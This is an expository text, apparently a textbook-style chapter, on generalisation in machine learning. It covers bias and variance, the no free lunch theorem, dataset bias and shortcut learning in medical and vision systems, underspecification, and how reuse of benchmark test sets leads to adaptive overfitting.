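Bias is the distance between the average prediction and the truth. Variance measures how much the prediction changes from one sample to another. In the example, the line's error of 2.9 consists of 1.0 of noise, 1.7 of squared bias and 0.2 of variance. The cubic and the degree-9 polynomial have no bias, but their variances are 0.4 and 5.1.

Course notes from the University of Washington explain that variance vanishes as the sample grows, because large samples all start to look the same. More data does not remove bias. Collecting ten labels at each of the ten inputs instead of one cuts every variance to a tenth. The error of the degree-9 polynomial drops from 6.1 to 1.5 and the line's from 2.9 to 2.7, so the polynomial, previously the worst of the three models, now has a lower error than the line.

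These figures depend on knowing $g$, but an analyst with one real sample knows neither $g$ nor $\bar f$. The Washington notes suggest drawing bootstrap resamples and treating them as new training sets. This gives a fair idea of the variance, but separating the bias from the noise is still difficult.

Bias is also easy to confuse with the error of the best model in the class, discussed in the previous section. Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, argue that the two are not equivalent. Even when the class contains the true curve, the average fitted curve can differ from it, as it does with penalised methods.

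### The same split for nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour method predicts the label of an input by averaging the labels of the $k$ training inputs closest to it. If the training inputs are fixed and the noise terms are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of that average is $\sigma^2/k$. The bias is the difference between the true value at the input and the average true value at its neighbours, and it usually grows with $k$ because the added neighbours are further away.

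For example, suppose there is one training case at every whole number, with $g(x)=x^2/10$ and $\sigma^2=1$, and we predict a fresh label at one of those inputs. With $k=5$, the prediction at $x=0$ averages five labels whose means are 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.4, so it is 0.2 too high on average. For odd $k$, the bias is $(k^2-1)/120$ at every input.

| $k$ | Variance | Squared bias | Error on a fresh label |
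|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.004 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 1.24 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 1.30 |
| 11 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 2.09 |

With $k=1$ the method is a lookup table, and its error is $2\sigma^2$, the same value the optimism formula gave for a lookup table. Five neighbours are best here. The best $k$ would be smaller if the curve were steeper and larger if the labels were noisier.

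### Buying lower variance

Regularisation covers methods that reduce overfitting by holding a model back from the closest possible fit. Ridge regression, for instance, adds a penalty on large coefficients $w_j$ and minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i-f_w(x_i)\big)^2+\lambda\sum_j w_j^2$$

For a model with a single coefficient, $f_w(x)=wx$, the solution is the least-squares estimate multiplied by $s/(s+\lambda)$, where $s=\sum x_i^2$. Setting $\lambda=s$ therefore halves the estimate. Suppose the true coefficient is 1 and the least-squares estimate is unbiased with a variance of 1. Halving it cuts the variance to 0.25 but adds a bias of 0.5, so the expected squared error in the coefficient falls from 1 to 0.5. If the true coefficient is 3, the same penalty causes a bias of 1.5 and the error rises to 2.5. This penalty therefore reduces the error only when the true coefficient is small enough.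 Analysts usually choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation.

Early stopping has a similar effect. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, improves the coefficients in small steps. With one coefficient and squared loss, each step covers a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to the least-squares estimate. If that fraction is a tenth and training starts from zero, the coefficient has covered 52% of the distance after 7 steps and 99% after 44. Stopping at step 7 therefore gives almost the same result as the ridge penalty that halves the estimate, and it biases the coefficient towards its starting point. With many coefficients, training first settles the combinations that the data determine well, so stopping early leaves the poorly determined ones near their starting values.

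Averaging over models is often cheaper in bias. If $M$ models each have variance $v$ and every pair of them has correlation $\rho$, their average has variance

$$v\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}\Big)$$

If 50 models each have variance $v=1$ and the correlation between any two is $\rho=0.4$, their average has a variance of about 0.41. Adding more models cannot bring it below 0.4, because the models share some of their errors. Averaging does not change the bias if all the models come from the same procedure. Bagging, which Leo Breiman published in 1996, trains each model on a different bootstrap resample. Since each resample leaves out some cases, the individual models can be somewhat more biased than one trained on all the data.

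The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in *Thinking about statistical modeling, overfitting, and generalization error* that regularisation makes estimates less variable, but not necessarily less complex. An average of 50 models, for example, is not simpler than one of them.

### The U-shaped curve and Recht's objection

Textbooks concluded from examples like these that bias falls and variance rises as a model class grows, so error on new cases follows a U-shaped curve. A course at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, still teaches that "the best model is neither the least nor the most flexible one". *The Elements of Statistical Learning* warns that a model with no training error "is overfit to the training data and will typically generalize poorly".

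Ben Recht, a professor at Berkeley, attacked this lesson in *Overfitting to theories of overfitting* (2025). He accepts the decomposition, which is always true for squared loss, but regards it as little more than a clever definition. It contains "nothing that suggests these terms need to trade off", and both bias and variance can be zero. Whether one rises as the other falls depends on which models the analyst compares and how they define complexity. Recht considers the usual advice harmful because it discourages people from using large models that work well. He recommends collecting as much data as possible, finding many models that fit the training set perfectly, and keeping the one with the lowest error on the test set. He admits that finding those models involves "a lot of magic".

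Experiments suggest that the bias-variance trade-off does not always hold. In *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018), Neal, Mittal and colleagues found that test error kept falling as they widened their networks. Neal argued in a thesis, *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019), that textbooks should stop presenting the trade-off as universal. Other researchers observed double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as model size increases.

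Counting coefficients can also give a poor idea of a polynomial's variance. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, compared polynomials of degree 2 and degree 15 with a third model, also of degree 15, that had a penalty which grew with the power of $x$. On three problems and at every sample size, the penalised polynomial matched or beat both of the others, because it uses high powers only when they are needed to fit the data.

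Defenders of the trade-off reply that it was never meant as a law. In a forum discussion of Recht's post, *overfitting to theories of overfitting*, a computer science student argued that the trade-off corrects beginners, who tend to assume that if fitting is good, more fitting must be better. A commenter under Gelman's post cites a more technical defence from the textbook *An Introduction to Statistical Learning*, which is that the number of parameters is the wrong measure of flexibility, and the U-shape fails to appear only because people plot error against the number of parameters. This defence may save the principle but makes it less useful, because an analyst needs to know a model's flexibility before seeing its test error.

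The case for the trade-off is strongest for small samples and plain least squares. As long as there are no more coefficients than examples, adding a coefficient to a least-squares fit never lowers the variance, and it raises the average variance at the training inputs by $\sigma^2/n$. That increase is a tenth of the noise variance with 10 examples and negligible with 10,000. Recht's recipe would also do badly on the ten points above if polynomials were the only candidates, because the only polynomial of degree 9 or less that fits all ten has an error of 6.1. Setting points aside for a test would leave fewer for fitting. The trade-off is therefore a sound warning about unpenalised models and scarce data, but it is no reason to reject a model merely because it is large or has no training error.

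### Wolpert's theorem

Every method so far favours some functions over others. Ridge regression favours small coefficients, and nearest neighbours favours functions that change slowly. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that no such preference can be proved to give a lower error rate on unseen inputs than the rest whatever the problem.

In its simplest form, the theorem concerns $N$ possible inputs, each with a label of 0 or 1. A target function $f$ fixes all the labels, so there are $2^N$ possible targets. A learner $A$ sees the correct labels of some of the inputs, and $E_{\text{off}}(A,f)$ is its error rate on the inputs it has not seen. Then for every learner, and whichever inputs it sees,

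$$\frac{1}{2^N}\sum_f E_{\text{off}}(A,f)=\frac12$$

Averaged uniformly over all targets, every learner has the same error off the training set. With $k$ possible labels, the average is $1-1/k$.

An example with three inputs, $a$, $b$ and $c$, shows why. With binary labels there are eight possible targets, each written as the labels of $a$, $b$ and $c$ in order. Learners are given only the labels of $a$ and $b$. One learner, the copier, predicts that $c$ has the same label as $b$, and another, the contrarian, predicts the opposite label.

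| Labels of $a$ and $b$ | Targets that fit | Copier's prediction for $c$ | Contrarian's prediction for $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 000, 001 | 0, wrong for 001 | 1, wrong for 000 |
| 0, 1 | 010, 011 | 1, wrong for 010 | 0, wrong for 011 |
| 1, 0 | 100, 101 | 0, wrong for 101 | 1, wrong for 100 |
| 1, 1 | 110, 111 | 1, wrong for 110 | 0, wrong for 111 |

Each learner is wrong on four of the eight targets. The same is true of any other learner, because the two targets in each row disagree about $c$, so any answer is right for one and wrong for the other. A learner that picks 1 with probability $q$ is wrong with probability $q$ for one target and $1-q$ for the other, so its average error is also one half. With more unseen inputs, the same argument applies to each of them separately.

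Wolpert's own example compares cross-validation with "anti-cross-validation", which picks the learning method with the highest error on held-out data instead of the lowest. Loosely speaking, any two methods each outperform the other on equally many targets, so anti-cross-validation does better than cross-validation on as many targets as it does worse.

The result depends on the loss function. In a working paper, Wolpert notes that squared loss allows some distinctions between learners even without any assumption about the target. If the labels are 0 and 1, a learner that always predicts 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 on every target, whereas one that predicts 0 or 1 averages 0.5 across all targets. The first learner has a lower average error only because it predicts the midpoint, and it has learned nothing about the unseen labels.

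The theorem is compatible with the guarantees of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which hold for any distribution. Suppose someone fixes one rule in advance, a target is then drawn uniformly from all the possible ones, and the rule is tested on 20 training inputs. It gets all 20 right with probability $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. If that happens, the rule will still be wrong on about half of the remaining inputs. The guarantee holds all the same, because it only limits how often samples are misleading. Wolpert argued that one cannot reverse the guarantee and infer from a low training error, a small VC dimension and a large sample that error off the training set is probably low. That inference also needs some reason to think that the rule had a fair chance of being good in the first place.

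### Real problems are not drawn uniformly

An obvious objection to the no free lunch theorems is that nobody faces a target drawn uniformly from all possible functions. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make this precise in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Almost all long strings of labels are incompressible. If 1,000 labels are chosen by coin toss, the probability that any program at least 20 bits shorter than the list can reproduce them is at most $2^{-19}$, about one in half a million.

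Unlike random labels, real labels can often be compressed substantially using a trained model. If the model assigns probability $p(y\mid x)$ to the correct label, that label can be encoded in about $-\log_2 p(y\mid x)$ bits. Suppose a model is right about 95% of the time on 10,000 binary labels and always gives its preferred answer a probability of 95%. The labels then take about 2,900 bits. If the model and the decoding program take another 3,000, the total is 5,900 bits instead of 10,000. Random labels would allow a saving this large with a probability below $2^{-4000}$. Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of standard image datasets and a range of tabular datasets in this way, and most of the labels shrank well below their original size.

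They also found that neural networks favour simple patterns. They generated number sequences from short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from $(2+i)\times i$, and measured the probability that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, assigned to each. This probability fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for the sequence. Untrained GPT-2 networks, whose coefficients were random, also produced repetitive sequences far more often than coin tosses would. In another test, networks designed for images learned to predict airline delays and advertising clicks from tables rearranged as pictures, although the tables had no spatial structure.

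From this they conclude that one flexible learner with a preference for simplicity can serve many problems, so the no free lunch theorems do not show that every problem needs its own specially designed learner. Held-out data can settle much of the remaining choice between models. By the union bound, 20,000 held-out examples are enough to measure the error of 100 million candidate models to within about 2.4 percentage points, with 99% confidence.

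Wolpert does not dispute that real problems have structure. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he describes the uniform distribution as a tool for proving results, not a description of the world. He claims that one cannot justify even cross-validation without some assumption about which problems occur. The evidence on compression supports one such assumption, that labels tend to come from short programs. The tendency may be weaker than this evidence suggests, because researchers mostly collect and publish datasets in which they expect to find a pattern.

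Even without that reservation, the evidence covers only labels already seen. Different rules fit the same sample equally well but give different outputs on unseen inputs, as $f(x)=x$ and the cubic do. Preferring the simplest rule because simple rules have worked before means using past experience to predict future cases, the step Hume questioned. Wolpert wrote in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* that fitting a function to a training set for use in the real world "is implicitly predicated on an assumption about the physical universe". A learner needs such an inductive bias to generalise at all, and the sample alone cannot justify it.

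## 2011 to 2021: biased datasets and shortcuts in working systems

By 2011 computer vision researchers had built many collections of labelled photographs, most of them meant to be as varied as possible. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) tested twelve of these collections with "Name That Dataset", training a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each and measuring how often it could identify the source of a new image. If all twelve had been random samples of the same visual world, no classifier could have beaten guessing, which is right 8% of the time. Theirs was right 39% of the time, and on cropped pictures of cars from five collections it was right 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 tended to show cars from the side, for example, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

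Models also did worse on data from outside the collection they were trained on. Torralba and Efros trained programs to find images containing a car and scored them by average precision, which is 100 if every image with a car ranks above every image without one. The average score was 53.4 on new images from the same collection and 27.5 on images from the other collections. When the task was to locate each car within an image, the average fell from 72.4 to 44.8. But a program trained on ImageNet to find people scored 20.7 on ImageNet and 33.9 on the other collections, because some of them were much easier.

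Torralba and Efros also estimated how useful training images from one collection are for a detector tested on another. For a car detector tested on PASCAL, one LabelMe example was worth about 0.26 of a PASCAL example, so 1,000 LabelMe cars helped about as much as 260 PASCAL cars.

Torralba and Efros suspected several causes. Keyword searches return only certain kinds of picture, and photographers tend to photograph the same object in similar ways. Almost all the mugs in an image search, for example, had their handles on the right. Collections also contain too few pictures without the object. Nearly every photograph of a boat shows water, so without many pictures of lakes and rivers without boats, a program can learn to detect water instead of boats.

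### The same game with larger collections

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game of naming an image's source dataset, using collections of 12 million to 2 billion images built for training general-purpose models. A neural network trained on a million images from each of three collections (YFCC, CC and DataComp) identified the source of new images with 84.7% accuracy, against 33.3% for guessing. With six collections it reached 69.2%, against 16.7%. Twenty machine learning researchers averaged 45.4% on the three-way task, although they could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked. As a control, Liu and He split one collection at random into three. A network could memorise which image belonged to which part, but its accuracy on new images stayed at about 33%.

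A network with only 7,000 parameters still reached 72.4%, far above the human score. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, suspected that networks were using something other than the content of the pictures. The collections' images had different original sizes, and resizing them to a standard size leaves faint traces. When Saleknia and Sabokrou gave trained networks 1,000 meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. Shrinking every image to 112 pixels across before enlarging it to 224 cut one network's accuracy from 84.2% to 70.9%. Grouping images by content, without using the collections' names, matched the true sources only 47% of the time.

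That last figure probably understates the differences in content. Automatic grouping sorts images by their largest differences, such as animals versus buildings, and can miss smaller differences between the collections. A simple classifier trained on the same content features reached 66.9%, though those features may still have contained traces of image size. So it is still unclear how much of the 84.7% comes from content.

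Being able to tell which collection an image came from is only indirect evidence about generalisation. Liu and He also trained a separate model on each of the six collections, using a task that needs no labels. The model with the lowest loss on each collection was the one trained on that collection. A model trained on a mixture of all six, with the same total number of images, had the lowest average loss.

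### Why a held-out set cannot expose a shortcut

A trace of resizing does no harm if it is unrelated to the label. But if most pictures of one class come from one website, the trace predicts the class, and a model can use it. A feature that predicts the label in the collected data but not in use is called a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that many apparently unrelated failures of neural networks are cases of networks relying on shortcuts. For instance, networks have failed to recognise cows on a beach because cows in the training photographs usually stood on grass.

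Suppose half the photographs in a collection show cows, and a rule that labels a photograph "cow" whenever it contains grass is right for 95% of the collection. A rule based on the animal's shape is right for 90%, because some animals are partly hidden. When the system is used, half the pictures still show cows, but grass is equally common with and without them.

| Rule | Training error | Held-out error | Error in use |
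|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Shape | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Training favours the grass rule because it has the lower training error. The held-out photographs come from the same collection, so they contain the same link between cows and grass, and the grass rule has the lower error there too. Its generalisation gap is zero and its shift gap is 45 points. More photographs from the same source would only give a more precise estimate of the 5%. Importance weighting could help if the collection had enough photographs of cows off grass to weight up, and if someone had recorded the background.

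Geirhos and colleagues distinguish shortcuts from overfitting. An overfitted rule fails on held-out data drawn from the same distribution as the training data, whereas a shortcut fails only on data that differ systematically from it. They demonstrated this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved, because it had learned their positions. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it processes every part of an image in the same way. This inductive bias helps here, but the designer has to know that position should not matter.

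Animals also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues report an experiment in which rats navigated a maze by smelling the different paints. The rats had seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, which was surprising given their poor colour vision.

### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found the same problem in medicine. Their 158,323 chest X-rays came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a neural network on X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai, and tested it on other patients from both places and on the Indiana X-rays. They measured accuracy by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher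 score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

The network's AUC was 0.931 on new patients from the two training sources but 0.815 in Indiana. Much of the higher figure came from recognising the hospital. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Mount Sinai therefore supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled data, while the NIH supplied 80% of the other X-rays. A score that depends only on the hospital ranks a pair correctly when the pneumonia case is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH. If ties count as half, its AUC is the average of the two percentages:

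$$\frac{0.91+0.80}{2}\approx0.86$$

Zech and colleagues found that a score based only on which hospital an X-ray came from had an AUC of 0.861 on the test set. Such a score can't distinguish between patients at the same hospital. Within each hospital, the network trained on the pooled data had an AUC of only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, about the same as networks trained on that hospital alone.

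Another network could identify the source of more than 99.9% of X-rays from either place. Technicians place a metal token on the patient to mark left or right, and the tokens differ between hospitals. But most other regions of the image also revealed the source, so covering the tokens would not have hidden it.

They built five training collections to test whether differences in disease rates cause the problem. Every collection had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The collections differed only in how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

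| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The network trained on the balanced collection scored worst on the usual held-out test and best in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise, since only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the pattern fits the explanation. An analyst who chose among these networks by held-out AUC would have picked the one that did worst at a new hospital.

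Testing a model at another hospital will not catch every shortcut. Zech and colleagues describe how a model trained to detect collapsed lungs may learn to spot the chest tube that doctors use to treat the condition. Such a model could score well at every hospital and still miss the untreated patients in an emergency department who most need a diagnosis.

### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

In 2020 researchers reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays very accurately. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, published in a journal in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined such systems with methods that show which image features influence a prediction. They concluded that the networks relied on confounding factors, which are features linked to the label for reasons other than the disease.

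Many early collections took their COVID-19 images from one set of hospitals and their other images from another. This is more extreme than the last row of the table above, because any feature that identifies the source, such as a text marker or the patient's position, also identifies the label.

Using data from a single institution avoids that shortcut, but the data can still change over time. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a COVID-19 model on a collection of patients seen at one institution between February 2020 and February 2021. The model had an AUC of 0.76 on held-out patients from that collection, but 0.67 on another collection from the same institution that extended to January 2022.

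### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic, which sells electronic health records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. The company reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

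Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan and reported an AUC of 0.63 in 2021. According to Patient Safety Solutions, the model raised alerts for 18% of patients, only 12% of its alerts were correct, and it missed 67% of sepsis cases.

Not all of the drop is a shift gap, because Epic and the Michigan team also measured different things. Epic defined sepsis by billing codes. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports a study author's view that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes are imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so an alert that depends on the order may come too late to be useful. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic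 Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites external tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

These results no longer apply to hospitals that have switched to the version Epic released in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The new version had a higher AUC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. But in August 2025 more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original.

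Each of the four systems had first adjusted the new model to its own past patients, so the study does not show how well the model works at a hospital that skips this step. Even after this adjustment, the alert threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. At those settings, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis.

The choice of label also still matters. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the new version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. The same scores had an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis they used. Under the definition that gave 0.89, the AUC fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before a doctor had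 ordered a lactate test, a common sign that someone already suspects sepsis. The AUC did not fall when they counted only predictions made before orders for blood cultures or antibiotics.

### Error rates by skin type and sex

Average accuracy on a held-out set can also hide frequent errors on a group that the set hardly contains. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial systems, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing collection of faces and 86.2% of another, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced collection from photographs of members of parliament in three African and three European countries. The systems misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

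If darker-skinned women are 7% of a test set, a system that is wrong on 34.7% of them and 1% of everyone else has an overall error of only 3.4%. The companies' training data were private, so the audit could not establish why the systems made these errors, but it showed that a low overall error does not guarantee a low error for every group.

The 2018 figures are out of date. In 2019 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini re-tested the three systems and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw the feature.

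### Models with equal held-out error

The held-out scores in the pneumonia experiment differed, though in a misleading direction. In other cases, models with nearly the same held-out error behave differently in use. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many such models.

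They illustrate this with an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person infects $\beta$ others a day while almost everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for $D$ days on average. The number of infected people then grows at first at a daily rate of

$$r=\beta-\frac1D$$

Early case counts can be used to estimate $r$, but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. For example, $\beta=0.3$ with $D=10$ and $\beta=0.7$ with $D=2$ both give $r=0.2$. The two versions fit the early weeks equally well, and would predict any held-out early days equally well. But the first predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts 4.5%.

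Large neural networks have far more freedom than this. D'Amour and colleagues trained networks that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines their starting coefficients and the order of the training examples. The networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out images, but their accuracy varied much more on altered images or, for a model that detects eye disease, on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. If a team trains one network and checks only its held-out error, part of the network's behaviour in use therefore depends on chance. Testing several networks under the conditions they will meet in use can reveal the differences, as long as the team can anticipate those conditions.

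### Training methods meant to resist shift

By then, researchers had proposed many ways to train models that stay accurate under a shift. Most use data from several sources, such as hospitals, and look for patterns that all the sources share. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice and compared three such methods with ordinary training. CORAL makes the statistics of a network's internal features similar across sources. Invariant risk minimisation looks for features for which the same final classifier works best in every source. Group DRO minimises the loss on whichever source or group currently has the highest loss.

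One dataset consists of small images of lymph node tissue, which a model must classify as containing a tumour or not. The training images come from three hospitals. Ordinary training gave an accuracy of 93.2% on new images from those hospitals and 70.3% on images from a hospital not in the training data. At the new hospital, group DRO reached 68.4%, invariant risk minimisation 64.2% and CORAL 59.5%. The differences between methods are not reliable, because changing only the random seed moved accuracy at the new hospital by 6 points or more, which is another example of underspecification. But none of the methods eliminated the drop in accuracy at the new hospital, and they also failed to eliminate the drop on most of the other datasets.

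Group DRO did help on a dataset of online comments, where the task is to detect abuse and the groups depend on which identities a comment mentions. It raised the lowest group accuracy from 56% to 70%. All of these groups appeared in the training data, whereas reweighting cannot make up for a hospital that is missing from the training data.

Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz similarly reported in 2020 that carefully tuned ordinary training matched the specialised methods on seven image datasets. In late 2021 the WILDS team added unlabelled data to its datasets, including some from the settings where the models would be used, and also found that methods designed to use it had limited success.

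Later work has overturned part of this result, mainly by using knowledge about each problem. In 2023 Irena Gao and colleagues improved on the best previous accuracy under shift by 3.2 to 15.2 percentage points on three datasets, including the tissue images. Hospitals stain tissue in slightly different shades, so the team randomly varied the stain colour during training, which stopped the network from relying on it. For wildlife camera images, they pasted animals onto backgrounds from other cameras. A general-purpose method would not have included either change, because someone first had to know, for example, that a hospital's stain colour does not indicate cancer.

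## 2015 to 2021: what happens when everyone reuses the same test set

Researchers who propose a training method usually test it on a benchmark, a public dataset with a fixed test set that everyone uses to compare results. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, traces this practice to the late 1980s, when David Aha made several datasets available for download in the UCI machine learning repository. It was new for a whole field to reuse the same split, although the idea of splitting data into training and test sets was already old.

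A held-out set gives a fair estimate of a model's population risk only if nobody used that set to choose the model. When a researcher reads a test score, changes the model and tests again, the new model depends on the test labels, even though no test case enters the training data. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) adds that each published model carries some information about the test set, which newer models inherit. Adaptive overfitting occurs when test error falls below population risk because people have adapted their models to the test set.

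### 400 models or 400 guesses

Suppose a test set has 10,000 examples, each labelled 0 or 1. If a team fixes 400 models before seeing any test score, the union bound guarantees with 95% confidence that even the best-scoring model's test accuracy is at most about 2 percentage points above its true accuracy.

An analyst who reacts to the scores can do much more damage with the same number of submissions:

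1. Submit 400 lists of random labels and note the accuracy of each.
2. Flip every label in the lists that scored below 50%.
3. For each test case, take the majority vote of the 400 lists, breaking ties at random.

The accuracy of a random list has a standard deviation of 0.5 points around 50%, so after the flipping the lists are right on 50.4% of cases on average. For any one case, about 201.6 of the 400 votes will be right, with a standard deviation of 10. The majority is therefore right with probability $\Phi(0.16)$, or 56%, where $\Phi$ is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of a point. For $k$ guesses and $n$ labels,

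$$\text{apparent accuracy}\approx\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right)$$

With 10,000 guesses it reaches 79%. The analyst has learned nothing that would help to predict any other case.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe a slightly weaker version that discards the low-scoring lists instead of flipping them, which would give 54.5% here. They tried it on 12,000 random labels, using 4,000 of them to calculate the scores. The vote's score on those 4,000 rose as the number of guesses grew, but its accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed close to 50%.

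The 2-point limit does not apply to the vote, because the vote is not one of the 400 lists. It depends on 400 yes-or-no answers, one for each list, so it could have been any of $2^{400}$ votes. The union bound over all of these allows an error of 12 points, which covers the analyst's 6-point gain. Each answer can double the number of models the analyst might end up with, so a natural remedy is to reveal less.

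Analysts can also overfit a test set while trying to be careful. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 held-out cases and 10,000 attributes, all unrelated to the labels. The analyst keeps an attribute only if its correlation with the label has the same sign on both sets and is at least one standard error from zero on both. About 500 attributes pass by chance. A classifier that combined 500 of them was right on over 63% of the held-out cases, although its true accuracy was 50%. Cross-validation would have failed here too, as it did with the 5,000 random predictors.

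### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed putting an algorithm between the analyst and the held-out set. The analyst can do anything with the training set but can only ask the algorithm, which they called Thresholdout, for averages such as a model's accuracy. It has a threshold $T$, for instance 0.04, and a budget $B$, and works as follows:

1. Add a little random noise to the threshold.
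2. For each question, calculate the average on the training set and on the held-out set.
3. If the two differ by less than the threshold plus some fresh noise, return the training average.
4. Otherwise, return the held-out average with noise added, subtract one from the budget, and draw new noise for the threshold.
5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

If a model is right on 70% of training cases and 68% of held-out cases, the analyst usually sees 70%. If it is right on 90% and 68%, the analyst sees a figure close to 68%. The analyst therefore learns little about the held-out set unless a model has overfitted the training set, and even then the noise hides the exact figure.

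The proof uses differential privacy, a condition from research on protecting personal data. It requires that changing any one case barely changes the probability of any answer. Answers that hardly depend on individual cases cannot reveal much about the chance features of the sample. The condition still holds after repeated use, though in a weaker form, even when each question depends on earlier answers. In the blog post *The reusable holdout* (2015), Hardt explains that this makes it suitable for analysts who change their approach as they work.

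The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size $n$ of the held-out set, provided the number that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than $n^2$. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats this quadratic limit as a weakness and proposes another method for confirming hypotheses before publication. The theorem's constants are also large. It requires about 16 million held-out cases to keep 400 answers within 10 points of the truth with 95% confidence when at most ten questions reveal overfitting. Dwork and colleagues used much less noise in their simulation than the theorem requires, and it still prevented the overfitting. When they made 20 of the attributes weakly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

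### The Ladder

A competition needs less than this, because its leaderboard only has to show each team's best score so far. Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, uses a step size $\eta$ and treats each submission as follows:

1. Calculate the submission's error on the held-out labels.
2. If it is lower than the team's best published error by more than $\eta$, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$.
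3. Otherwise, show the old best error again.

The first submission always gets a score. Suppose the step is 1 point and the guesser's first list gets a published error of 50%. A later list gets a new score only if its error is below 49%, which is true of about one random list in 44. If the new score is 49%, the next list must have an error below 48%, which is true of about one in 30,000. The guesser therefore learns almost nothing about most of the 400 lists.

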